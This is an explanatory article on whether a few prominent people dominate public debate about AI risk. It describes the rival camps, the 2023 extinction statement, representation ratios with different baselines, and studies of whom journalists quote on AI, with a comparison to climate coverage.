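# Do a few amplified voices dominate public debate about AI risk?

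## What does it mean to say a few voices dominate the debate on AI risk?

AI risk is any harm that artificial intelligence may cause, from biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. People debate it in newspapers and parliaments, on social platforms, in films and in best-selling books. Critics who otherwise agree on little complain that a small number of people lead this debate while everyone else mostly listens. They name different people, including the heads of AI companies, a circle of donors and the researchers they fund, a handful of famous scientists, and commentators in California and Britain.

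The claim that a few voices dominate is partly factual, because researchers can count whom journalists quote and whose posts people read. It also depends on how much attention each group ought to get, which researchers can't settle by counting.

### The risks and the camps

AI risk covers much more than extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most, and sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories. The most common worry, at about one answer in ten, was deliberate misuse by criminals and other bad actors. Other researchers named careless use, misinformation, lost jobs, bias, privacy, systems whose workings nobody can inspect, the power of the few companies that own the computers, energy and water use, or the decay of human skills. Some worried most about hype, and a few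 feared that progress would stall. Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future, was one of the 51 categories.

People who speak publicly about AI risk tend to fall into camps. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, written for journalists new to the field, describes roughly five, counting company heads as a separate camp. Justen discloses a tie to one of them through an employer that receives money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work.

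Company leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind build the most advanced systems and also warn about them.

The core group of existential-risk advocates is the AI safety community, made up of researchers, nonprofits and donors whose main concern is catastrophic or existential risk from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its longest-standing prominent voice, was a teenage enthusiast for superhuman AI in the 1990s and now wants development to stop. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told an interviewer that little time remains to prevent superhuman AI from killing everyone, as KPBS (2025) reported. Much of the community's money and staff comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Members of the AI safety community disagree with one another, for example about Anthropic,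 which some regard as the cautious company that might prevent disaster and others regard as hypocritical.

Researchers who study AI's present harms, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, united in the mid-2010s over evidence of racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing software. Their allies have since also raised concerns about copyright, water and energy use, and the treatment of data workers.

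Opponents of regulation include the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

Populist critics joined the debate most recently. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists" who see the technology as one more way for corporate elites to gather power, and who have mostly protested and voted against data centres. They come from both left and right. In July 2025 Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both opposed a plan to punish US states that regulate AI, and the Senate rejected the plan by 99 votes to 1.

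*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an older piece in Schneier on Security, divided the debate into people worried about the far future, people alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes already in use, and people with commercial or national-security interests. So the camps shift, and many informed people belong to none. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI is a "normal technology", transformative in the way electricity was. Their essay was widely read, but Justen notes that nobody holds conferences or lobbies for the thesis. Justen also says that university researchers in general no longer shape the public conversation.

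### How extinction reached the headlines

Few people outside specialist forums discussed extinction by AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, but Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the companies with the most to lose, did not. Yudkowsky thought it was too weak and wrote in *TIME* magazine that enforcement might require an airstrike on a rogue data centre.

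Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. This time company heads signed, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They are two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for deep learning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) opened with the famous names.

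The Center's stated aims were to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. Keeping the statement to one sentence helped, because people who disagree about causes, dates, probabilities and remedies can all sign a sentence that mentions none of them. The statement was also a clear example of amplification, which here means anything that gives a message more reach than its author would have unaided: press coverage, a ranking algorithm, paid promotion or, in this case, the signatories' fame. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told reporters the same day that bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weaponization also mattered, but the statement left these out, so they did not get the same amplification.

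In June 2023 *TIME* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. A CNN media newsletter, written in the week of the extinction statement, complained of too little coverage. It said newsrooms had treated the warning as "just another headline" and some major outlets had left it off their home pages. Observers formed opposite impressions of the same few weeks, so there is good reason to distrust impressions of how much coverage AI risk receives.

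Justen recalls that a backlash followed from two groups. Researchers who study present harms asked why speculative dangers should get the attention, and technology enthusiasts called those dangers fantasies.

### Four complaints and a reply

The charge that **industry dominates** the debate begins with the industry's money. O'Donovan and colleagues write that the companies behind the largest models have both financial power and "discursive power", the ability to shape debates. Most of the researchers they surveyed agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. That finding supports the charge only indirectly, because it concerns research more than public debate. A harsher version of the charge is that company heads talk about extinction because it serves them as advertising, as a distraction, or as a way to get rules that shut out smaller rivals.

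Others say that **the AI safety community dominates**. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that a few donors financed hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk. She says journalists quote the resulting warnings without mentioning the movements behind them, effective altruism and the "rationalist" community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. In her words, the result is "not a grassroots movement. It's a top down one." Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks took up her research, called the network a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and said its "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI.

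Some people who want AI regulated also make this complaint. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that ignores its experienced aviation engineers and pays bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs will one day fly drones into people. Greenwood wants ordinary, boring regulation but objects to the choice of experts. There is little dispute about the scale of the spending, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put at hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, much of it meant to persuade elite institutions. But Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network is "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suppose. Hundreds of groups can use similar language without anyone directing them.

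A third group of critics says that **a few powerful people drown out ordinary researchers**. O'Donovan and colleagues group company heads with prominent scientists, since either may crowd out the thousands who work on the technology day to day. This complaint would stand even if companies and donors had no influence, because it also covers scientists such as Hinton and Bengio.

The final complaint is that **rich English-speaking countries dominate** the debate. The camps in Justen's guide, for example, have their roots in the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington and Oxford, and the guide discusses China mainly as a competitor that American factions promise to beat. O'Donovan and colleagues set out to widen the debate, but even they ran their survey only in English.

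The opposing view is that the prominent people say what many experts think. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that experts with no tie to the big companies are as worried as those inside them, and cites a survey of 1,580 researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, and Bengio began campaigning on the issue the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company and is not worried, as Alexander acknowledges. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the corporate-stunt theory is "demonstrably false" because the concerns are decades old, according to the record at openparliament.ca, though he allowed that company heads may sometimes exaggerate.

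Alexander is a leading figure among the rationalists and appears on Weiss-Blatt's list, so he is not neutral, but his evidence still has to be answered. It addresses the charge that the warnings are unrepresentative or insincere, but it doesn't settle whether a few voices dominate the debate, because a view can be common among experts while ten people do nearly all the talking.

The complaints about industry and about the AI safety community also call for conflicting remedies. If companies control the debate, the remedy is to listen to their critics and regulate them, whereas if safety donors control it, the companies are the injured party, which is roughly Sacks's position, and should be regulated less. One attempt to reconcile the complaints treats the two groups as a single network. Salon (2024) argued that the people warning most loudly of doom had done more than anyone to start the race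 they deplore. There is some truth to this, since in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalists' main forum, has boasted that its ideas influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

The overlap between industry and AI safety makes dominance hard to measure. Amodei runs an AI company, but he was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, years before that company existed. Researchers studying the same newspapers may find that either group dominates, depending on whether they classify his quotations as "industry" or "AI safety".

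### Two ways to measure dominance

"Dominate" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. Concentration is the share of all attention that goes to the most visible few, for example the ten most quoted people or the top 1% of accounts. It requires no opinion about who deserves attention. The representation ratio does require one, because it compares a group's share of attention with its share of some baseline, the population chosen for comparison:

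representation ratio = share of attention ÷ share of the baseline

Above 1, the group is over-represented. Below 1, it is under-represented.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and newspapers quote them 1,000 times in a year. One group of 100 researchers makes up 10% of the field but gets 500 of the quotations, or 50%. The ratio of its share of quotations to its share of the field is 50 ÷ 10 = 5. The other 900 researchers get the remaining half, so their ratio is 50 ÷ 90, or about 0.56. On average, a member of the first group is quoted nine times as often as a researcher outside it.

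Now suppose that journalists spread the group's 500 quotations evenly, five to a member. The ten most quoted people in the field then have 50 quotations between them, or 5% of the total, so concentration is low even though the group is heavily over-represented. Concentration can also be high without any over-representation. Suppose ten stars get 60 quotations each, one of them belongs to the group, and the other 400 quotations are divided between the group and everyone else in proportion to their numbers. The top ten now have 60% of the quotations, but the group gets 60 + 40 = 100, which matches its 10% share of the field, so its ratio is 1.

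The larger a group's share of the baseline, the lower its maximum ratio. A group that makes up 10% of the baseline can't score above 10, and one that makes up half can't score above 2, even if journalists quote nobody else. Unless researchers weight quotations by readership, the ratio also counts a quotation in the last paragraph of a trade newsletter the same as one on a front page.

### Compared with whom?

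Most of the disagreement hides in the baseline. Suppose that people in the United States supply half of all quotations about AI risk, again an invented figure. The verdict then runs from slight neglect to gross excess:

| Baseline | US share of the baseline | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered O’Donovan and colleagues | 25% | 2 |
| People who have published on the specific risk in the story | 60% (invented) | 0.8 |
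| World population | about 4% | about 12 |
| People exposed to the harm in the story | 10% (invented) | 5 |

**All AI researchers** make a convenient baseline because they know the technology and can be counted through their papers, but the count depends on who qualifies as an AI researcher. O'Donovan and colleagues drew on everyone who had posted a paper in one of four computer-science categories over about four years. These 165,226 authors included social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields. That definition counts an engineer who improves image recognition as much as a specialist in how advanced systems fail, and neither needs to know anything about labour markets. The field is also demographically skewed. Of those who answered the survey, 81% were men and 17% worked in low- and middle-income countries, where more than four-fifths of humanity lives. Coverage that matched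 this baseline could therefore still consist mostly of men in rich countries.

Judging speakers by **relevant expertise** would address the complaint about the image-recognition engineer. Weiss-Blatt's review of a documentary film, *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (Techdirt, 2026), objects to featuring Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer science, alongside Yudkowsky, whom it introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. The review calls this false balance because equal time implies equal standing. The principle is sound, as journalists learned from their mistakes in covering climate change, but it is harder to apply to AI risk. If the test is scientific distinction, Hinton and Bengio pass easily, and they take extinction seriously. If it is years of work on the particular problem, Yudkowsky has more than almost anyone. Greenwood would look for experience in keeping real machines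 safe, which might exclude all four. The subject has no agreed qualification, and forecasts about systems that do not yet exist have no track record to check.

O'Donovan and colleagues add two cautions. The first is to be sceptical of experts with a financial or political stake, which would mean relying less on both company heads and funded advocates. The second comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who described a "certainty trough" in which people closest to a technology tend to be less sure about it than people one step removed. Because confident people give good quotations, reporters may choose the wrong experts. O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support MacKenzie's idea, but they found that worries varied widely across researchers, and a researcher can be quite certain of an unusual worry.

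**World population** is a democratic baseline, since everyone will live with the consequences of AI and so has a claim to a say in what risks to run. It works well for countries, sexes or income groups, but gives absurd results for professions, because quoting any computer scientist at all would wildly over-represent computer scientists. A deeper objection is that news about a danger is partly a search for the truth, and some people may have better judgement than others. In January 2020 epidemiologists were a tiny fraction of the world's people, and newspapers that had quoted them in proportion would have served their readers badly. If some small group, in whatever country, has thought longest and best about AI, a well-run debate would give that group a ratio far above 1.

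That argument deserves more weight than critics of concentration usually give it, but it shows only that a high ratio can be deserved. To show that a particular ratio is deserved, its defenders need evidence of good judgement that doesn't itself depend on prominence. Otherwise they are using people's fame to justify that fame. The argument also doesn't cover questions of value, such as whether a country should accept a small chance of catastrophe in exchange for faster medical research. On those questions, the opinions of epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers should count no more than anyone else's.

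**People exposed to harm** have a different kind of knowledge. A clerk who was refused a benefit by a faulty system may notice what its designers missed. Feminist sociologists have long argued that a person's social position shapes which problems they see, and in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 8% of women named bias as their chief worry, compared with 4% of men. But people harmed by a technology do not necessarily understand what caused the harm. Exposure also depends on the risk. Illustrators are far more exposed than most people to competition from image generators, but everyone is exposed to extinction, so for that risk the baseline is again the world population. A researcher using this baseline must therefore first decide which risks count, which is what the camps disagree about.

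None of the four baselines is right for every purpose. A study of whether readers get accurate information about how AI systems fail should compare sources with relevant experts, while a study of whose interests the debate serves should use population or exposure. Critics make a mistake when they calculate with one baseline and draw a conclusion that requires another.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

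"A few voices dominate" usually combines four claims: that a few people get most of the attention, that what they say differs from what a fair sample would say, that their prominence changes what the public believes, and that it changes what governments do. Any of these can be true without the next. Ten people might get all the attention and still accurately report the views of their field. They might misreport those views without changing what the public believes. A warning that doesn't change public opinion might still persuade a senator.

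Each of these claims also needs different evidence. Counts of quotations, followers or airtime can show concentration. Showing skew requires comparing the content of coverage with a baseline, such as a survey of researchers. Showing changes in belief requires experiments, or surveys that follow the same people over time. Influence on policy is the hardest to establish, because it requires some reason to think that the government would otherwise have acted differently.

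Sacks jumps from claims about money to a claim about what the public believes. His evidence is a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The two countries also differ in their press, their politics and their recent experience of economic growth, so the gap can't be pinned on any one cause. Adelstein's reply to Sacks offers a better test, though a rough one. If a campaign about extinction had worked, people should be afraid of extinction, but most say they fear cheating, bias and job loss. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, likewise found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns. These findings count against a large effect on beliefs about extinction, but years of alarming talk may still have made people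 more suspicious of AI in general.

Weiss-Blatt similarly links headlines to laws, remarking that strict AI bills appeared around the world "shortly after" the wave of doom stories in 2023. Some did, but the European Commission had proposed the European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious law of the period, in April 2021. The 99–1 vote of 2025 also pleased existential-risk advocates, researchers of present harms and populists, so we can't tell from the result alone which of them, if any, influenced the senators.

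Even the claim about attention, the simplest of the four to check, often goes unchecked. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers' opinions and assumed, without counting, that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate. Weiss-Blatt counted organisations and donations, which measure what someone spent on being heard, but not how often journalists quoted the people on the payroll or how often they quoted anybody else.

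## Whom do journalists quote on AI?

*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed count of names in AI news, but it stops in September 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The researchers listed the 150 most cited academic AI experts in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, then counted how often the news had mentioned each one.

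They built the lists from Google Scholar, an index of academic papers, by selecting people with university email addresses who listed their field as AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks. They then searched a news database for each name alongside AI keywords, covering 114 major outlets (34 British and 80 American) from September 1980 onwards. They left out Alan Turing, who had died 65 years earlier but still had hundreds of mentions, and another British scholar who lacked reliable data, which left 149 names on the British list.

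The ten most mentioned scholars received 76.9% of all mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while 92 of the 149 British scholars and 84 of the 150 Americans were never mentioned. In each country, the unmentioned scholars together had more than half of the list's citations, so they were not obscure.

With citations as the baseline, the representation ratios come out as follows.

| Group | Share of mentions | Share of citations | Representation ratio |
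|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned, UK | 76.9% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Ten most mentioned, US | 70.0% | 7.9% | 8.9 |
| Ten most cited, UK | 7.5% | 27.4% | 0.3 |
| Ten most cited, US | 3.6% | 20.2% | 0.2 |
| Scholars with industry posts, UK | 56.6% | 15.0% | 3.8 |
| Scholars with industry posts, US | 71.9% | 19.3% | 3.7 |

The ten most *cited* scholars got very little of the attention, but this finding is easy to misstate. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) mistakenly reported that they got 70% of it.

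The ratios of 8.5 and 8.9 are less damning than they look, because the ten people were selected for being mentioned most. Even if editors had chosen names at random, some would have come up more often than others, and the top ten would probably have scored above 1. Citations are also a rough measure of standing. Popular books and textbooks raise their writers' citation counts on Google Scholar, and a physicist in a team of thousands is credited with every citation to the team's papers. None of this affects the finding of high concentration.

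### The advantage of a company post

The figures for industry are a fairer test, because Brennen and colleagues defined that group without looking at who had been in the news. They counted scholars as industry-affiliated only if a for-profit company clearly employed them, and ignored ties to small start-ups. Across both countries, 16% of the scholars were industry-affiliated. This group received 18.3% of the citations and 64.8% of the mentions, so its share of mentions was 3.5 times its share of citations and about 4 times its share of scholars. Nine of the twelve people with more than 30 mentions had strong industry ties.

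Brennen and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how a scholar's mentions varied with citations, years in research, gender, discipline and industry affiliation, holding the other factors fixed in each case. They used a negative binomial model, which suits counts in which a few people score far above everyone else. Industry affiliation was the strongest predictor. The model estimated that scholars with an industry post received, on average, 34.6 times as many mentions in Britain as otherwise similar scholars, and 20.6 times as many in the United States.

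The advantage was large, but its size is uncertain, so those multipliers are best quoted with their margins of error. If the published standard errors are on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for this kind of model, the 95% range runs from about 11 to 108 for Britain and from about 9 to 48 for the United States. The raw averages, which need no model, show a smaller gap, with about eight times as many mentions per person in Britain and eleven times as many in the United States.

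Citations, by contrast, had no statistically significant relation to mentions. But the lists included only the most cited people in the country, so journalists may still consider academic standing. A reporter may well prefer a leading scientist to an unknown one without caring whether the scientist ranks 20th or 90th.

It is also unclear whether working in industry brings researchers press coverage or press coverage helps them get industry jobs. Brennen and colleagues recorded where people worked in 2019 but counted mentions back to 1980. If a professor became famous in the 1990s and joined a technology company in 2015, two decades of earlier press coverage would be counted under industry. Companies were hiring prominent researchers at the time, and may have chosen some of them partly for their prominence.

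Some of the "academics" were hardly academics, such as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had a university address on Google Scholar. A search for names also finds people whom reporters write about but don't quote, so the head of a company is mentioned whenever the company makes news.

The biggest limit here is that Brennen and colleagues did not separate stories about danger from other AI coverage. Their keywords picked up AI of every kind, including new products and scientific advances. They also counted only people on their lists, so the figures leave out politicians, campaigners and Elon Musk. The ten scholars received 70% or more of the mentions of eminent academics, which is far less than 70% of the debate.

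### Companies, universities and everyone else

Other researchers have counted sources by the kind of organisation they come from. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets in 2018. A third of the unique sources came from industry and 17% from universities. Industry sources outnumbered government sources by six to one. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reported that most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, and that 12% of the articles referred to Musk. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and an article about a product launch would normally quote the company.

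In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found a much larger industry share in *The New York Times*. In a sample of articles from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted and 61% of those mentioned worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of those mentioned came from civil society organisations.

The two studies cover different countries and newspapers and count different things, so they can't show that industry's share doubled in six years. Barakat gives no sample size. The sample also seems to include stories only loosely about AI, since one of those discussed is about a lawsuit by X, Musk's social platform, against a group that studies online hate. Barakat works for The Maybe, a public-interest firm concerned with the politics of technology. She says the results are likely to hold at other mainstream outlets, but a study of one newspaper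 over three months can't establish that.

Barakat's reading of the articles also found that *The New York Times* tended to call company people "experts" without qualification, but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". One article named company insiders but attributed the opposing case to unnamed "civil society groups and academics". Its readers learned what the critics feared but not who they were, so the article couldn't make any of those critics better known.

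In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reviewed the wider research and found a similar pattern in Canada, where researchers found "very few critical voices" in established media. A review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues likewise found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant. Nielsen worked on both of the British studies, so his review is not fully independent of them. He also reports that many computer scientists complain in private that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. Most of the research he cites predates the boom that followed ChatGPT.

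### Whether sources change the story

If company sources mostly speak well of AI, quoting them more should make coverage more positive. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, looked for this effect in 208 articles that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Trained coders recorded each article's sources and whether it focused more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks.

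Vicsek and colleagues asked whether a source had a stake in the particular product under discussion, which is more precise than asking whether the source worked for a company. A university researcher, for example, might have a stake in a system built in their own laboratory. When every source had such a stake, 71% of articles emphasised benefits, compared with 12% when no source did or the article had no sources.

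Some of that gap must come from the choice of story, since a reporter describing a new product calls its makers and one investigating a wrongful arrest calls lawyers. The subject may therefore determine both the sources and the tone. Journalists can also disagree with their sources. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 21% still focused mainly on AI's costs, usually because the journalists added their own criticism. *The New York Times* did this in 38% of such articles and *The Wall Street Journal* in 7%.

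Reliance on company sources did not produce much hype either, by which Vicsek and colleagues mean grandiose expectations of the "game-changing" kind. Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment at AI's failure to live up to earlier promises, and disappointment was the more common of the two. Hype usually took up a sentence or two and came from industry people with a stake in the product. Even *The Wall Street Journal*, which had the most favourable coverage of the three newspapers, ran whole articles attacking hype.

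The same data show roughly which sources journalists cite in critical articles. Vicsek and colleagues published the tone of articles for each type of source, and their figures can be regrouped to show the types of source cited in articles of each tone. An article may cite several types.

| Type of source | All 208 articles | 77 articles stressing costs | 95 articles stressing benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
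| Company or business | 75% | 61% | 83% |
| Expert or researcher outside companies | 64% | 60% | 61% |
| Government or politician | 17% | 29% | 5% |
| Former company employee | 15% | 23% | 11% |
| Activist | 4% | 9% | 1% |

Critical articles quoted company sources less often than other articles did, though most still quoted at least one. Politicians and former employees, such as Timnit Gebru after Google dismissed her, partly replaced company sources in the critical articles. Independent researchers appeared about equally often in both kinds of article. Activists appeared in only eight articles in total.

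"Costs" here covers more than AI risk. It includes the complaint that AI doesn't work very well, which was the most common criticism, and only a few of the articles mentioned a threat to humanity. Even so, the table gives reason not to apply Barakat's 67% to coverage of AI risk, because industry's share of the sources probably falls when the news is bad.

### Who speaks in stories about extinction

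The closest evidence on existential risk in particular is a master's dissertation, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025). Horváthová searched British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found 196 relevant articles in 33 newspapers. Most of the articles mentioned existential risk only in passing. Horváthová chose five for close reading, to cover the range of themes and opinions, and analysed their language, their sources and the interests they might serve.

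Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton appeared repeatedly in the articles. The articles typically mentioned extinction by quoting someone important, then moved on to jobs, disinformation or competition with China, with little explanation of how a catastrophe might happen. They grouped academics and company leaders together as "experts". All the sources were men from rich countries. Only one article, an opinion piece in *The Guardian*, seriously questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings.

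Five articles can show how a familiar pattern works but not how common it is, especially when the researcher picked them for variety. Horváthová acknowledges approaching the subject as a left-wing critic of corporate power who already thought the press paid too much attention to a distant apocalypse.

One of the dissertation's findings seems to support Nirit Weiss-Blatt's complaint that journalists quote people from effective altruism without naming the movement. According to Horváthová, all five articles mentioned figures or institutions involved with effective altruism, and none referred to the movement itself. But the count depends on a broad definition of involvement. The dissertation describes Altman as a prominent member, which is doubtful, and wrongly names the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute. A stricter definition might well lower the count.

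Ryazanov and colleagues studied a far larger sample of 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian). They compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after, and found that the monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They used software to label the situation described in each sentence about AI. The labels for people making statements and people in positions of leadership became relatively more common, and the researchers conclude that leaders and experts had come to play a bigger part in the discussion. However, the "statement" label also covered chatbots, to which reporters increasingly attributed remarks. The study also counted kinds of sentence rather than individual speakers, so it can't show whether journalists were quoting a few prominent people or many different ones.

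No known study from 2025 or 2026 counts the sources quoted specifically in coverage of AI risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies with country and politics, and the 2026 study by Vicsek and colleagues uses articles from 2021 and 2022. There is good evidence that industry people are prominent in AI news in general, but only suggestive evidence about who dominates news on AI's dangers. A researcher could fill this gap fairly easily by listing everyone quoted in a year of articles about AI risk and publishing the top ten's share of the quotes.

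### Why the same people keep appearing

Brennen and colleagues interviewed 17 British technology journalists and five AI researchers. Much of what they heard concerned practical pressures, starting with deadlines, rather than anyone's wish to control the debate. A reporter with a few hours to finish a story needs someone who will answer the phone, understand the question and say something usable. A new source takes time to find and may turn out to be dull, so it is safer to call someone who has done it well before. One journalist described the habit as especially strong in broadcasting, where "once you find somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well", you stick with that person, perhaps for too long. Speaking well in interviews is a different skill from the one that earns researchers citations.

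Lack of specialist knowledge makes the habit stronger. As newsrooms have cut specialist jobs, more science stories have gone to general reporters. They can't easily tell which of two unfamiliar professors knows more, so they rely on titles and well-known institutions. Some journalists at tabloids and online outlets also have to meet traffic targets, which favours subjects that have already drawn readers.

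**Press offices** make some sources much easier to find than others. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Companies send announcements with a story and a quotation ready to use. Some of the journalists firmly denied writing articles from press releases, but others said they did so regularly. Universities have press offices too, but many can't match the effort of a large technology company.

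Quotations then spread through copying. Journalists watch one another's work to avoid missing stories, and some admitted to lifting quotations from other outlets or from press releases. A tabloid reporter said of this that "you're basically bridging the line with stealing". One interview can become a dozen mentions without the researcher speaking to anyone else. Brennen and colleagues set their database to remove near-duplicates, but a rewritten article with the same quotation might still count as a new mention. Some of the concentration they measured may therefore come from a few conversations that other newsrooms reused.

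A simple model shows how far copying alone could concentrate mentions. Suppose that 150 equally good experts have each appeared in one article, and that every later reporter picks a name at random from past articles. Someone with two mentions is then twice as likely to get the next one as someone with one. In the long run, the ten luckiest experts together receive about 24% of all mentions on average, compared with 7% if reporters spread them evenly. Copying can therefore produce a lot of inequality without any difference in merit, but 24% is far below the 70% and 77% that Brennen and colleagues found, so something else must have contributed. The model unrealistically gives every expert a first mention, which most of the real scholars never had. Real experts also differ in ways that matter to reporters, such as fluency, fame and employer.

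Some AI researchers hold **dual posts** at a company and a university. From about the middle of the 2010s, large companies hired many leading AI researchers. After complaints that this was emptying university departments, some companies let their recruits keep a university job as well. "Every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", one journalist said, with some exaggeration. A researcher with both jobs has a professor's authority and the help of a company's publicity staff, and a reporter who calls a professor for an independent view of one company's claims may be talking to an employee of another.

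Ryazanov and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and Hekman, who found that a small group of "AI alpha journalists" wrote a disproportionate share of the coverage. One of them, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles that four British and American outlets published over 11 years. Such specialists may know the field well enough to look beyond the obvious names. But when a few people write so much of the coverage, their contacts and tastes also strongly influence who gets quoted.

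None of these steps is unique to AI, and they can all happen without a conspiracy or even a preference for industry. They would also favour an articulate doomsayer with a good press team over a cautious specialist without one, so the pattern is hard to treat as evidence for any one complaint about who runs the debate.

### A comparison with climate science

If these habits are general, coverage of other sciences should show the same inequality. Climate change is the best comparison because it is also a disputed danger that the press has covered for decades. In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared 386 prominent climate contrarians, who reject the mainstream view of climate change, with the 386 most cited climate scientists. They searched for the names of both groups in about 100,000 English-language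 media articles dating up to 2016.

Media attention was very unequal among the climate scientists. They appeared in 57.5 articles each on average, but half appeared in five or fewer, while the most visible appeared in more than 1,000. The less visible half therefore had at most about 4% of the group's appearances, compared with none for the less visible half of the AI lists. Petersen and colleagues do not give a share for the top ten, and the two studies used different databases, so the two fields cannot be ranked exactly by inequality. Still, it is clearly normal for leading climate scientists, too, to get little or no press coverage.

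How much coverage contrarians get relative to scientists depends on which outlets and people one counts. Across all media, contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than scientists, but in 30 mainstream outlets the difference was under 1%. Many of the contrarians were politicians or business people, and only 224 had published any climate research. Petersen and colleagues compared those 224 with the 224 most cited scientists, and in the mainstream outlets the scientists led by 38%.

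The scientists' lead in media appearances was small compared with their lead in citations, of which they had 7.6 times as many as the contrarians. In this last comparison, the contrarians had about 42% of the two groups' media appearances and about 12% of their citations, a representation ratio of 3.6. The ratio for AI scholars with industry posts was 3.5.

Those two numbers are close partly by luck. Petersen and colleagues chose the most-cited scientists, which pushes the contrarians' share of citations down and their ratio up. They found many of the contrarians through a database of climate deniers and the speakers' lists of a contrarian conference, where well-known people are likely to turn up. In *Addendum* (2020), Petersen, Vincent and Westerling acknowledged that merely showing one group to be more visible and the other more cited would be circular. They also made clear that "visibility"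 meant only that an article mentioned a person's name, whether to praise the person or to demolish their argument.

The ratios also support different conclusions. Contrarians by definition disagree with nearly all climate scientists, so a high ratio for them is direct evidence that the press gave a fringe view more room than its scientific support warranted. Industry researchers are grouped by employer, not by opinion, and may hold the same range of views as university researchers, so their high ratio isn't evidence that the press gave a fringe view too much room.

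AI news is not unusual in quoting the same few people, or in giving some experts several times the attention that their citations would predict. It does seem to differ in which experts get the extra attention and which outlets give it to them. Climate contrarians owed their overall lead to blogs and minor websites, and to people who were not scientists. The AI scholars with company posts had their advantage in major newspapers and broadcasters, and many of them were commenting on a technology that their employers were selling.

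## Which AI risks does the news report, and does this differ by country?

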